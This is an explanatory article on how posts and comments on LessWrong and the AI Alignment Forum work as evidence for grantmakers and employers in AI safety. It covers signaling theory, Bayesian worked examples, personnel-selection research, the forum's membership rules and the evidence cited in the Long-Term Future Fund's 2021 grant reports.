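# Public forum writing as a hiring and grant signal in AI safety

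## What a public post can tell a grantmaker or employer

Forum writing here means the posts and comments a person has published on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum. AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. People who want a grant, fellowship or job in the field often hear that they should write on these two sites. This advice assumes that grantmakers and employers see such writing and learn something about the writer from it.

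LessWrong is a web forum about reasoning and, increasingly, about AI. In 2018, the team that runs it launched the Alignment Forum, a narrower site for researchers who study how to make powerful AI systems act in line with human values. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, the two sites share a database, and anything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong. A member or administrator can also promote a LessWrong post to the Alignment Forum. Only a small group of vetted members can post on the Alignment Forum without review.

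Readers on both sites vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. Users also earn karma from other people's votes on what they write, and it determines how much their own votes count. According to LessWrong's reference page on voting, by jimrandomh and other contributors, an ordinary vote is worth one point, or two once the voter has 1,000 karma. A "strong" vote is worth one point from a newcomer, six from a user with 1,000 karma, ten at 25,000 and sixteen at 500,000.

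A selector is anyone who decides on a grant, a fellowship place or a job. Funders, such as the now-closed Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), pay people, many of whom have no employer, to carry out a project. Fellowships such as MATS place people with an experienced mentor for a limited period of research. Employers include small nonprofit research groups and the safety teams of AI companies.

### The selector's problem

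*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes hiring as an investment under uncertainty. An employer does not know how productive an applicant is at the time of hiring and may not find out for some time. A grantmaker is in the same position, often with less chance to correct a mistake, since the money may be spent before the results are in.

In most professions, a degree or licence reduces uncertainty about an applicant because somebody has already checked them against an agreed standard. Parts of AI safety have no such standard. John Wentworth, an independent researcher whom the LTFF had funded several times, told newcomers that a PhD was "definitely not a formal requirement" and that nobody yet knew the right combination of background knowledge. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (Wentworth, 2021) attributes this to the field's lack of a paradigm, meaning that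 researchers do not share a way of framing the problem and so have little basis for certifying one another. His description fits conceptual research best. In experimental work with machine-learning systems, code and conference papers already serve as partial credentials.

Selectors also have little time. Wentworth's own applications took him about a day each to write, and decisions came back in roughly a month. That speed suits good applicants, but poor ones can fill in a day-long form almost as easily, and Wentworth wrote of a "giant pile" of applications from people with no account of how their project would help. Selectors want a signal that separates applicants quickly and that weaker ones cannot easily copy.

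### A costly signal, a sample of work, an introduction

A signal is something observable about an applicant that changes a selector's estimate of qualities the selector cannot see directly. Spence used the word more narrowly, for characteristics that applicants can alter at some cost, such as education, and called the unalterable ones "indices". His central result is that a signal separates applicants only if it costs able people less than it costs others, because otherwise everyone facing the same reward makes the same choice.

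His worked example has two groups. Members of the less able group are worth 1 to an employer and members of the able group 2. Reaching education level *y* costs a less able person *y* and an able person *y*/2, with cost covering time and mental strain as well as money. Suppose the employer believes that everyone at or above some level *y*\* is able, and pays 2 to those people and 1 to the rest. A less able person stays out if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, that is, if *y*\* is above 1. An able person acquires the education if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, that is, if *y*\* is below 2. With any threshold between 1 and 2, the able invest, the others do not, and experience confirms what the employer believed. Put generally:

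cost to an able person < reward < cost to a less able person

A forum post mostly takes time to produce. In an invented example, a good post raises the writer's chance of a $50,000 grant by ten percentage points, which makes it worth $5,000. Someone who already understands the subject needs 40 hours to write it, and someone who does not needs 400, most of them spent learning. At $30 an hour, that time costs $1,200 for the first person and $12,000 for the second, so only the first writes the post. If the second person could produce something equally convincing in 100 hours, or in an afternoon with an AI system doing the drafting, it would cost them less than $5,000, and a grantmaker could no longer use the post to tell the two apart.

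Several of Spence's further results apply fairly well to the forums. Every threshold between 1 and 2 sorts people perfectly, so raising it within that range only wastes effort. Likewise, if one solid post is enough to tell applicants apart, expecting five wastes their time. In some equilibria, everyone acquires the credential because employers penalize those who lack it, so having it conveys no information. The same would be true of a post that every applicant writes because every guide recommends it. A signal can also work for one kind of job and fail for another, because the effort it takes may be related to one ability but not another. People who find it easy to write an essay about deceptive AI are probably better at conceptual research, but it is much less clear whether they are better at running a large computing cluster.

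He also noticed that employers can hold false beliefs indefinitely if those beliefs keep certain people away, because the employers never see how those people perform. A funder who only backs applicants with public writing will never learn how the others would have done.

Spence's model fits forum posts imperfectly. In his example, education doesn't make anyone more productive and helps applicants only by sorting them, whereas a forum post may be the same kind of work the grant would pay for. Wentworth told would-be independent researchers that writing up their ideas, and the intuitions behind them, is a central part of the job. To that extent a post is a work sample, and the selector can judge its reasoning without considering how hard it was to produce. But a sample is useful only to a selector who reads it and can tell good from bad. A selector who does neither may still get some information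 from the post as a signal in Spence's sense, from the fact that it exists and that knowledgeable people thought well of it.

Posts also introduce people to each other. Someone leaves a careful comment, the author answers, and a year later one of them can vouch for the other. Wentworth expected steady posting and commenting to produce such connections eventually, though he warned that it takes quite a while, particularly for people outside the San Francisco Bay Area. He described a trusted reference as one of the LTFF's alternatives to visible writing. The selector may then never open the post, and may rely instead on a referee whose opinion may come from private conversations that began in the comments.

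A post can be more useful as a sample of someone's work than as an introduction to other researchers, or less. A short, mistaken post is a poor sample, but it may be an excellent introduction if a senior researcher patiently corrects it. A long technical post that no one answers may be a good sample, but it is a poor introduction.

### From publication to decision

A physics graduate who has never posted before might write a post arguing that a common way of testing AI models for deception has a blind spot, and plan to cite it in a grant application.

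A member of the LessWrong team reviews every new user's first submission before readers see it, according to LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*. The standard reasons for rejection include introductory-level material about AI, failure to engage with earlier discussion, muddled reasoning, and an opening that doesn't make the point of the post clear. Some of these reasons reflect ability, but a newcomer can also be rejected for not knowing the house style, such as by leaving out links to earlier posts or copying over an essay from a personal blog without adapting it. The moderators say that their judgment is fallible and that they often disagree with one another. They publish what they reject, usually with an explanation, so outsiders can check their decisions, but a grantmaker or employer who looks only at the main site won't see the rejected posts.

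A post's score on LessWrong can mislead a grantmaker or employer in either direction. The site asks users to upvote what they want to see more of, rather than to judge whether an argument is correct or its author capable. One strong vote from a user with 25,000 karma counts as much as ten ordinary votes from newcomers. This may well improve the average judgment, since long-standing users have read more, but it also means that a score of 25 can reflect the opinion of three or four people. A low score is even harder to interpret, because it may only mean that few people opened the post.

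A selector could learn more from comments. If a specialist objects and the author answers well, the exchange is evidence that the author can handle a question they did not choose, which a polished document cannot provide. But specialists mostly don't comment. Wentworth wrote that experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising, partly because explaining what is wrong takes work and partly because there are too many posts to read. His remedy was to message people directly and ask for their opinion. An applicant who does not know this, or is too shy to do it, ends up with an empty comment section that looks the same as one under a bad post. An Alignment Forum member might promote the post, which would add an expert's endorsement, but only if a member comes across it.

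The graduate then links to the post in her application, but the selector may not click. A selector who does may have ten minutes for a post that needs an hour, or may know a lot about AI policy but little about testing for deception. That selector may be tempted to rely on the karma score or a familiar name among the commenters instead, and the post then no longer serves as a sample of the graduate's work. The selector also cannot see how long the post took, how many drafts it went through, or who helped.

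The decision also depends on the plan, the budget, the references and the other applicants, so a good post can raise the selector's opinion of the graduate considerably without getting her selected. A post can also influence the selector too much. A well-written argument about testing is weak evidence that she will finish a six-month project, but a selector who enjoyed reading it may forget to check whether she is likely to finish one.

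### A worked example with invented numbers

A selector can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a post should change their estimate of an applicant. In this example, which uses invented figures, 10% of 1,000 applicants are strong, meaning that they would do the work well. Among strong applicants, 40% have a good public post. Among weak ones, 5% do, through luck, help, or being better at writing than at research.

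| | Good post | No good post | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Weak applicants | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All applicants | 85 | 915 | 1,000 |

Before looking at any writing, the selector should give each applicant a 10% chance of being strong. That chance rises to 47% (40/85) for an applicant with a good post and falls to 6.6% (60/915) for one without.

A good post raises the estimated chance that an applicant is strong nearly fivefold, to 47%, while the lack of one lowers it by about a third. Strong applicants are eight times as likely as weak ones to have a good post (40% against 5%), so finding one is informative. Its absence changes the estimate less because most applicants in both groups have none (60% and 95%). A selector who required a good post would turn away 60 of the 100 strong applicants in this pool. Someone who funded every applicant with a good post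 would still back slightly more weak applicants than strong ones, so a good post should lead to a closer look and seldom to an immediate yes.

The absence of a post would be stronger evidence against an applicant if nearly every strong applicant could be expected to have written one. If 90% of strong applicants had posted instead of 40%, and the other numbers stayed the same, an applicant with no post would have only a 1.2% chance of being strong. Real cases can come close to this. Someone who reports two years of full-time independent alignment research but has nothing public to show for it would need to explain why, as would someone with no public writing who applies for money to write. But an engineer at a company that forbids publication, or an academic who publishes in journals, is unlikely to post whatever their ability, so the lack of a LessWrong post should barely change the estimate.

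The result is just as sensitive to the weak applicants' rate. If 20% of them had a post that passed for good, the estimate after seeing one would fall from 47% to 18%. Most of a post's value as evidence therefore depends on how hard it is for a weak applicant to produce, which is Spence's condition expressed in probabilities.

A selector might raise their estimate of an applicant because of a post, again because of its high karma, and again because of a warm reference. This is justified only if each item adds new information. If the referee knows the applicant only through the post, and the karma came from readers impressed by the same three paragraphs, the selector has counted one piece of evidence three times.

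### What personnel research says about samples of work

Invented rates can illustrate the logic, but they can't show how well work samples predict performance. Psychologists who study hiring have measured this for about a century, though in ordinary jobs. They usually report validity, the correlation between applicants' results on a hiring method and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the method predicts nothing, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly.

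For more than two decades, the standard summary of research on hiring methods was Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 paper, which ranked work samples highest. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reexamined the evidence in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* and lowered most of the figures. They argued that a statistical correction had inflated the earlier estimates. People who have already passed a selection process differ less from one another than applicants do, which shrinks any correlation measured among them. Earlier researchers had estimated this shrinkage in studies of applicants, then applied the same correction to studies of current employees, where the shrinkage is usually much smaller.

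| Method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | Level exceeded in about nine settings out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Work sample test | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 |

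In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same prepared questions and is scored against a common standard, whereas an unstructured interview is closer to a conversation. In a work sample test, applicants do part of the job under set conditions. The figure for work samples comes from 54 studies, 53 of which used current employees. The average correlation in the raw data was .26, which Sackett and colleagues raised to .33 to correct for unreliability in performance measures such as supervisors' ratings.

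The last column matters as much as the averages. In a follow-up for practitioners, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suggested reading the figure for structured interviews as .42 "plus or minus .24". So a carelessly designed interview can easily do worse than a good work sample, regardless of the averages.

The strongest later critique of the new ranking comes from Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025). In *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, they called the ranking flawed and misleading because it compares figures corrected for narrowed range with figures left uncorrected. They also objected to ranking methods, such as interviews, alongside traits, such as cognitive ability. The first objection matters here because part of the interview evidence was corrected and the work sample evidence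 was not. But Sackett and colleagues had already tested adding a correction for indirect narrowing to both. Interviews rose to .45 and work samples to .36, and the gap between them did not change. In *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) replied that most of the objections are unrelated to the principle being criticized.

The exact order at the top is therefore unsettled, and a selector choosing between a structured interview and a work test (a task that the selector sets during the application) should not put much weight on a difference of .09. The gap further down is more consistent, since both the 1998 and the 2022 figures place work samples well above unstructured interviews and far above years of experience. That favours looking at what people can do over relying on informal conversation or the length of a CV. Sackett and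 colleagues drew a similar but broader conclusion from the revised table, that methods that sample the behaviour a job requires tend to outperform methods that infer general traits.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI safety. The underlying studies mostly measure success by supervisors' ratings of overall performance, and an independent researcher on a grant has no supervisor. In *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues recommended using the averages as a guide to methods likely to prove useful, and warned against taking them as estimates for any particular setting. Work samples also suit people who already have the relevant skills, so they are a poor fit where applicants will learn the job after they arrive, which is roughly the case in a fellowship that trains newcomers.

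A forum post is not a work sample test of the kind used in those 54 studies. The closest method in the 1998 summary is probably "behavioral consistency", in which applicants describe their past achievements and raters score the descriptions. Schmidt and Hunter gave this method a validity of .45 and reference checks .26, but Sackett and colleagues left both out of their revised table because they lacked sufficient information. The newer ranking therefore has no estimate for the two methods that most resemble citing a post and naming a referee who met the applicant through it.

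A self-chosen post probably predicts less than a set task. In a set task, everyone answers the same question in the same time, so the selector can compare the answers directly. Applicants who submit posts have chosen their own subjects, and comparing an essay on AI policy with a small experiment on a language model is mostly guesswork. They have also chosen which post to show. If a writer produces something good one time in ten, a single set task has a 10% chance of showing the selector good work, but if she writes ten posts and submits the best, the chance is 65%. A post may also owe a great deal to a friend's comments or to an AI system, and a supervised task limits both kinds of help.

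A long posting history does tell an evaluator some things that a short test can't. People taking a short test under observation generally try as hard as they can, so the test measures their best effort, while performance on the job also depends on how hard they work when nobody is watching. Sackett and colleagues treat the choice between predicting "maximum" and "typical" performance as a strategic one for the employer. A single polished post is an extreme case of maximum performance, but two years of posts and comments, including hasty ones and replies to critics, come much closer to typical performance. A test also gives applicants a problem to work on, so it doesn't show how well they choose problems, which is a large part of an independent researcher's job. A funder deciding whether to pay someone to set their own agenda for a year therefore has more reason to read the applicant's old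 posts than an employer who needs an engineer to build what the team has already planned.

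## Alignment Forum membership and what it certifies

Alignment Forum membership is the closest thing the two sites have to a credential. The people who grant it have usually read the member's work already, so it looks like a shortcut to a selector who doesn't have time to read an applicant's old posts.

### How work reaches the forum

The Alignment Forum is in effect a filtered view of LessWrong. Members' work appears there automatically, while non-members can submit work directly or wait for it to be promoted from LessWrong.

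The AI Alignment Forum made direct submission easier in August 2021. According to its FAQ, a submission goes live on LessWrong at once and joins a review queue. The administrators decide within three days and give at least one sentence of explanation if they reject it. They also watch how LessWrong readers react, and a piece that several members are already discussing has a good chance of being promoted. Promotion lets an author answer comments on the promoted post, but not comment elsewhere on the forum.

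A post on the Alignment Forum doesn't show that its author is a member. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the forum and LessWrong, wrote in 2021 that most users with posts there were not members. An employer or grantmaker who sees a post on the forum can conclude only that someone with the power to promote it thought it belonged there.

The absence of promotion means even less. At one stage only eight people could promote a LessWrong post to the Alignment Forum, although any member could promote a comment. A LessWrong user complained that the choice among their own posts seemed arbitrary, since one on decision theory had been promoted and others they considered more relevant had not. One of the eight replied that they promoted posts "pretty haphazardly" and might never have promoted one they didn't know about before it was published. Members often promoted comments just because they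 wanted to reply to them. Habryka's impression in 2021 was that a few members did almost all the promoting.

The two sites also keep separate karma scores, so the same post can show a different number on each. Members' votes count towards Alignment Forum karma, the only score shown on that site. For someone hiring or awarding grants, the Alignment Forum score is closer to a small poll of specialists.

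### The published bar

The FAQ puts membership at about 50 to 100 and says the group "will not grow quickly". Several hundred researchers had contributed to the forum by then, so most contributors were not members. Members came from organizations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical alignment research, or collaborated with people there.

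Working on alignment professionally is not enough for membership, "even if you are doing really great work". The administrators are likely to offer membership only after several existing members are excited to see a person's work. The best path, according to the FAQ, is to write a lot of good alignment material on LessWrong and join the discussions there. The administrators watch both sites and may invite someone whose contributions are repeatedly promoted to the Alignment Forum. They are this selective partly because every member can decide what other researchers see on the forum.

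All of this dates from 2021. In November 2026 the AI Alignment Forum's page still had the same text and member count, and still used the name Open Philanthropy, which that organization has since dropped. There is no sign of a newer count or rule, so the figure of 50 to 100 is best treated as historical. Readers had complained that the page's reading list for newcomers was badly out of date, and the forum's staff agreed but had not yet fixed it. The team has also discussed renaming the forum, starting a broader one, or closing it and letting others fill the gap.

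### How a few members got in

An earlier exchange suggests that admissions were less orderly. A new member asked an administrator why their application had been approved. The administrator explained that for a while nobody had been paying active attention to promoting work or adding users. Then, before a blogging day at MIRI's summer fellowship, the administrator went through old applications and approved three or four people.

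The administrator described several ways to become a member. A person could write good comments on LessWrong and have them promoted, be someone whose name the administrator recognized from alignment work and whose work seemed good, or attend an event whose participants the team thought should have membership. In future, the administrator expected to read through a candidate's comments and ask, "would I reliably promote content like this?" The criteria for passing that test were harder to put into words.

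Membership doesn't always reflect a long public record. Some members may have got in through attendance or a familiar name, and a selector can't tell from a profile which ones did.

### The 2021 dispute

The most extensive public argument about the system began with *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), a complaint by a PhD student in interpretability, which studies what happens inside machine-learning models. He had applied through the website twice in 2020, adding details of his research the second time, and got no reply. He was also writing a review of interpretability papers with Owen Shen, who was a member, so Shen messaged a moderator he knew. The moderator suggested posting the review on LessWrong and promoting it from there. The two declined because Shen could post it on the forum himself.

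A third application also went unanswered. In April 2021, about six months after first applying, the student learned from Shen that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong until the moderators chose them. The review then went up with his name on it, but he couldn't reply to comments, so Shen had to. When they asked whether the review had changed anything, a moderator said no. They also learned that nobody was responsible for admitting members, and that the moderator was too busy to look into it for a few weeks.

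The student accepted that there should be a bar, but he wanted the forum to publish it and applicants to be able to reach moderators without knowing a member. He also objected to having to go through LessWrong to get in. He thought of it as a site about rationality, with a separate community from AI safety, and as an academic he didn't want his review to appear only there. He argued that many academics already regarded worries about advanced AI as fringe, and would take the field less seriously if they found its main forum closed to them.

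Habryka apologized for the experience but defended most of the system. The application form, which he quoted in the discussion of *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, began "We accept very few new members" and directed visitors to LessWrong. He explained that the team consulted applications when deciding whom to invite, and that applicants shouldn't expect a prompt reply. He described a member as closer to a curator than an author. The student called this "a huge shift in concepts" and said the website should make it clear. The student had been unable to answer comments because of a software bug affecting co-authors, which Habryka promised to fix.

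Habryka defended restricted access mainly as a way to protect quality. When his team was setting up the forum, nearly all the researchers it consulted said they wouldn't take part in an open one, because comments on open forums are usually poor. The filter was almost the only thing that attracted them. Outsiders could still comment on LessWrong, and good comments there usually appeared on the Alignment Forum within a day. He thought this was a much lower barrier than a journal's.

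He also estimated that explaining every decision not to promote something would take two or three full-time staff. He argued that trial memberships would need a lot of moderation too, and that people who failed them would feel hurt, as he had after internships he had known were unlikely to lead to a job.

The student replied that he had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get his post onto the forum. Anyone may submit to a conference, whereas a LessWrong author was left "waiting-and-hoping" that the right person would notice. He doubted that a one-sentence refusal would make people angrier than silence. Another participant distinguished reading the forum from contributing to it, which the argument had conflated. The forum had made alignment research much easier for the public to read than academic discussion usually is. After following the thread, this participant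 thought the forum was also easier to contribute to, but didn't expect academics to see it that way. Some of the forum's own users hadn't known that comments regularly moved there from LessWrong, or that the FAQ existed.

The student then asked whether his own record met the standard. Habryka answered that the team had considered him and decided it did not, although the review was "great". The student would need more highly relevant papers or "really great references". Habryka also suspected that he was missing much interpretability work because it appeared in computer science venues, and said he might later "feel really silly" about the decision. For a selector, this admission is the most important part of the thread, since it means a capable researcher could fall short because the administrators didn't follow the subfield.

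Habryka at first resisted a submission queue, but later in the discussion he sketched one with a three-day limit and a one-sentence explanation for refusals. The August FAQ included both features. The student had also asked for acceptance rates or examples of a sufficient record, but the FAQ contains neither.

### What a selector can infer

Membership is fairly good evidence that the administrators trust someone's judgment of other people's alignment research. That is relevant to a job evaluating grants or mentoring newcomers, but much less relevant to one building experiments. Membership also suggests a substantial record and some standing among established researchers, with the exceptions already described. The evidence may be old, though. The FAQ mentions no renewal or later review, so someone who joined in 2018 could still be a member without having written anything since.

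Membership adds little for a selector who has already read the member's posts and spoken to a referee from the forum. It is more useful to a selector who can't judge the work, such as a policy funder with a single technical applicant.

A selector can learn almost nothing from non-membership. In the earlier invented pool of 1,000 applicants, 100 are strong. If five of the strong applicants and one of the weak ones are members, a member has an 83% chance of being strong (5/6). A non-member has a 9.6% chance (95/994), barely below the 10% for the whole pool. Non-members may never have applied for membership, may publish in journals, or may be new to the field. Most people seeking a first grant or fellowship are new, and the FAQ reserves direct participation for "deeply established researchers".

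During the dispute, someone who had helped design the forum wrote that the membership standard was "very opaque and unpredictable" because it was hard to know who was suitable. The designers had tried to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible, hoping that outsiders would post on LessWrong and get promoted. Requiring membership for a job or grant would defeat that purpose.

Sources also disagree about whether the forum certifies quality at all. The FAQ describes its rating system as a form of peer review, but MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An alignment journal coming soon*, argue that online forums avoid the gaps and delays of existing journals but generally sacrifice "quality certification and institutional legitimacy". They plan to pay their journal's reviewers and credit them by name. A selector could at least learn from an acceptance there which piece of work had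 passed and who had reviewed it, neither of which can be learned from Alignment Forum membership.

### Whether selectors count it

No funder, fellowship or employer is known to have said publicly that it counts Alignment Forum membership in an applicant's favour. The evidence for this is stronger for employers than for funders, and individual selectors may still be impressed by membership without saying so.

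Google DeepMind advertised interpretability jobs on the Alignment Forum, where it could expect members to see them. Its ideal candidate had machine-learning engineering experience and had done some hands-on interpretability research with language models. The AIAF (2026) fellowship, an eight-week paid programme, asked for a strong machine-learning background and serious thought about alignment, and welcomed self-taught researchers. Its fellows work in teams towards a LessWrong post, so they produce forum writing during the programme. The Alignment Forum is often called AIAF too, but the shared initials alone don't show that the two are connected.

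The LTFF cited Alignment Forum posts when explaining some of its grants, but posts by non-members can also appear on the forum. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, also builds grantmaking tools, but this isn't evidence that the funders who use them consider membership.

An applicant therefore has more reason to seek promotion for a good post than to seek membership. In 2021, Habryka advised waiting a day after posting on LessWrong and then messaging the administrators, who would say within 24 hours whether they would promote the post. He was getting one or two such requests a month and thought he could handle ten times as many.

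## How the Long-Term Future Fund used forum writing

Until it closed in August 2026, the LTFF supported projects meant to reduce global catastrophic risks, mostly from AI. A small group of part-time fund managers decided which applications to fund. One of them often explained in a public payout report what had persuaded them, sometimes naming particular posts. Readers can therefore compare what one fund manager said about forum writing with what he and his colleagues cited when explaining their grants.

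### Habryka's three routes

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth summarized a "rough model" he had from Habryka of LessWrong, who was also a fund manager. To get a grant for alignment research, a person usually needed one of these:

- an application that clearly showed they understood the alignment problem and had a serious research strategy
- a reference from someone the fund managers knew and trusted
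- visible online material that showed the same understanding and strategy, with LessWrong posts and comments as the central example

Wentworth's model is second-hand. He was a grantee and knew some of the people who made the decisions, but he called his advice "inherently speculative" and said nobody at the fund had endorsed it. He was also writing in 2021, when funding was easier to get, and he guessed that most applicants got funded if they could clearly explain what the field's most important problems were and how they planned to solve them.

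Wentworth thought online material was probably the main way for newcomers to get a grant. A newcomer is unlikely to know anyone the fund managers trust. Few people wrote a strong application, partly because clear communication is hard and partly because many wrote as if to an academic funder. Habryka wished applicants would write as if they were emailing him about what they planned to do.

By this standard, a post had to show a strategy as well as knowledge. Wentworth told readers to explain which problems they considered central and why, how their tools would help, and what success would look like, and to give examples before the abstract parts. He also advised theorists to sketch an experiment that could test their ideas, and experimenters to sketch the theory behind their work. A sound technical result might be a good sample of someone's work but still fail to persuade Habryka if the post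 didn't explain why the result mattered.

In a public question session held by the Long-Term Future Fund (2020), a physicist asked Asya Bergal, another of its fund managers, how she would judge someone with a PhD outside AI safety. She said she checked whether the person's research was impressive for its field, looked at their academic credentials and asked their referees. She also put a lot of weight on the proposal and on her own impression after talking to the applicant. She didn't mention online writing. She didn't expect newcomers to have done any AI safety work, because she thought it was worth paying a smart person to find out whether they suited it.

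Bergal also listed reasons for rejecting applicants. Some proposed a project that only an exceptional person could make worthwhile, but had no track record in the area and no referee she trusted to judge them. Others had done research on similar topics, but it didn't seem very good. So a weak post could presumably hurt an applicant's chances more than having no post at all.

At the opposite extreme, one fund manager, when asked how to spend $1 billion, proposed expanding LessWrong and the EA Forum, a similar site for the effective altruism movement, and paying researchers who worked mainly on those sites. Peer evaluation would hold the researchers accountable. That manager saw the forums as a place to do research, with posts as the normal output.

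The voting system gave some weight to differences among managers, so an applicant's posts didn't need to appeal to all of them. Managers scored applications from −5 to +5, and an application needed an average of about 2.5 to pass. If five managers all mildly liked an applicant and gave a 2, the application would fail. If one of them had read the applicant's posts for years and gave a 5 instead, the average would rise to 2.6 and the application would pass.

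### The evidence cited for 35 grants

Three payout reports from 2021 provide a test of the model. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* explains nearly every grant at length. *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, gives somewhat shorter reasons. By the end of the year, the fund was making more grants with little staff time, and its December report, *Long-Term Future Fund*, also by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, gives only a line to many of them.

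The table covers every grant in those reports that went to a single person, named or anonymous, for that person's own research, including doctoral research. It leaves out money for hiring other people, taught degrees, self-study, books, travel, events and setting up organizations. A grant counts in a row if the evaluator cited that row's kind of evidence as a reason for confidence in the person or the project, so many grants count in several rows.

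| Evidence cited | May (13 grants) | July (8) | December (14) | All (35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum or blog posts | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Papers or other earlier research | 7 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| Referee or personal acquaintance | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Supervisor or collaborator the evaluator rated | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Degree, job or fellowship | 6 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| The proposal, or a conversation with the applicant | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
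| No reason given | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Another reader might mark a few grants differently in the rows for degrees and proposals, where reasons are hard to tell from descriptions. The row for posts requires less judgment. Its six grants went to Adam Shimi, Alexander Turner, David Manheim, John Wentworth, Logan Strohl and Alex Flint. For the first four, the evaluators named LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. For Strohl and Flint, they praised posts without saying in the text where the posts had appeared. None of the individual grants outside the counting rule rested on forum writing, so a broader rule would lower the share.

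Posts played a part in only about one grant in six. Wentworth called them the main route when advising independent alignment researchers, but the table also includes doctoral students and five people working on pandemics or philosophy. In the May and July reports, the evaluators cited posts for four of the seven grantees they described as doing independent research, and for only two of the other 14. Someone working alone may have little to show except what they have put online, while a doctoral student has a supervisor, a university and usually some papers.

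The three routes also overlapped. For all five of the May grants that cited posts, the evaluator also mentioned a referee, a personal connection or a trusted collaborator. Only Flint's grant seems to have rested on posts alone. In the table, 18 of the 35 grants count in more than one row. The reports can't show whether the posts led to the connections, as Wentworth said they would in time, or whether well-connected people wrote more.

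Whether a grant explanation cited posts depended largely on who wrote it. In May and July, Habryka cited posts for all four of the research grants he wrote about, while the other evaluators cited them for two of 17. His model therefore describes his own practice better than the fund's. He may have given posts more weight than his colleagues did, or the managers may have passed him the applicants whose writing he already knew.

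The count almost certainly understates the role of posts. In May, Evan Hubinger cited Wentworth's posts as a reason to fund him. In December, he recommended another $50,000 and wrote only that Wentworth's work had consistently impressed him. Shimi also received a second grant in December, with a similarly brief explanation. Counting these two December grants would raise the total from six to eight. Five of the 35 grants went to anonymous people, whose posts an evaluator can't cite without revealing who they are.

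Other grants do not appear in the reports. In its call *Apply to Effective Altruism Funds now*, EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, offered applicants an anonymous grant or a referral to a private donor. In 2021, EA Funds made public reporting optional for everyone, and two grantees asked the fund to leave them out of the December report. Grantees could also check what the fund wrote about them before publication, which probably led evaluators to criticize weak writing less harshly.

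The evaluators also gave their reasons after the decision, and the December report came out more than eight months later. By then an evaluator might remember a favourite post more easily than a quick look at a CV, or might prefer to cite something readers could check.

The most serious gap in the reports is that they cover only people who got money. Evaluators cited posts for 17% of these grants, but nobody knows what share of rejected applicants had posts just as good. If that share was also 17%, posts made no difference to applicants' chances. To settle the question, the fund would have had to publish similar information about its rejections.

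### Posts that persuaded, and grants without them

Shimi's application is the clearest example of how forum posts could help an applicant. He asked the Long-Term Future Fund for a year's support to do alignment research after a PhD in distributed computing, the study of how separate computers work together. Adam Gleave, who evaluated the application, didn't know that field well enough to judge Shimi's papers. He could see that they had appeared at reasonable conferences, including a leading one, and had only six citations. So he relied mainly on Shimi's recent writing about AI, which consisted of Alignment Forum posts.

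Gleave singled out a literature review on goal-directedness, or what it means for a system to pursue a goal. He called it an excellent introduction to the area and liked how it sorted the motivations behind earlier work. He concluded from it that Shimi could summarize other people's research well, a skill he thought universities and AI companies reward too little. The review also suggested that Shimi knew the subject well enough for his next project, an attempt to define goal-directedness formally.

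The review alone was not enough to earn Shimi a grant. Gleave set a fairly high bar for long independent projects because he thought it hard to be productive in isolation. Shimi's case was helped by his research experience from his PhD and his wish to join an organization eventually. Hubinger, then a guest manager at the fund, was also mentoring him for about an hour a week, so Hubinger did not vote. The fund gave Shimi $60,000, though Gleave was still unsure how well Shimi suited the field, since Shimi had worked in it so briefly.

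In the same report, Gleave explained the largest grant in the table, $250,000 for Amon Elders to do a PhD, without mentioning any forum writing. Elders had a master's degree with distinction from University College London, a year as a research assistant in Genoa, a third-author paper and a job as a machine-learning engineer. Five universities had offered him a place. His research plans were still tentative. Gleave hesitated to fund PhDs mainly because good students can usually find money elsewhere, so those who apply to a small fund have often been rejected by other funders. Elders was an exception because his nationality made him ineligible for most British funding.

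A lack of credentials didn't rule people out, at least for small sums. None of the managers had heard much about Marc-Everin Carauleanu, who had little record in AI safety and wanted to study how altruism evolved in humans. Hubinger thought the idea showed good research taste. He also spoke to Carauleanu and already knew the person Carauleanu would be working with. Hubinger wrote that the small request, $2,491, lowered the bar. Carauleanu planned to produce a paper or a blog post, so in his case the writing would come after the grant.

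Habryka recommended an $80,000 grant to Flint based almost entirely on Flint's posts. In the July report by Bergal and colleagues, he wrote that Flint's work was "among the best that independent researchers have produced" and credited Flint with exposing assumptions hidden in the way other researchers stated their problems. He also thought some of the posts lost something important when they simplified a problem, but that even this helped to show where the important parts were. Habryka had evidently read the posts closely, and he could not have learned any of this from a high karma score.

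Habryka had deeper doubts about Turner's research. Turner was a doctoral student working on impact measures, which are meant to stop an AI system from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Habryka thought this approach very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems of alignment, but Turner's way of working impressed him. On LessWrong, Turner had reviewed a long series of mathematics textbooks, asked publicly what he should study next, and published his own hypotheses early enough for people to criticize them.

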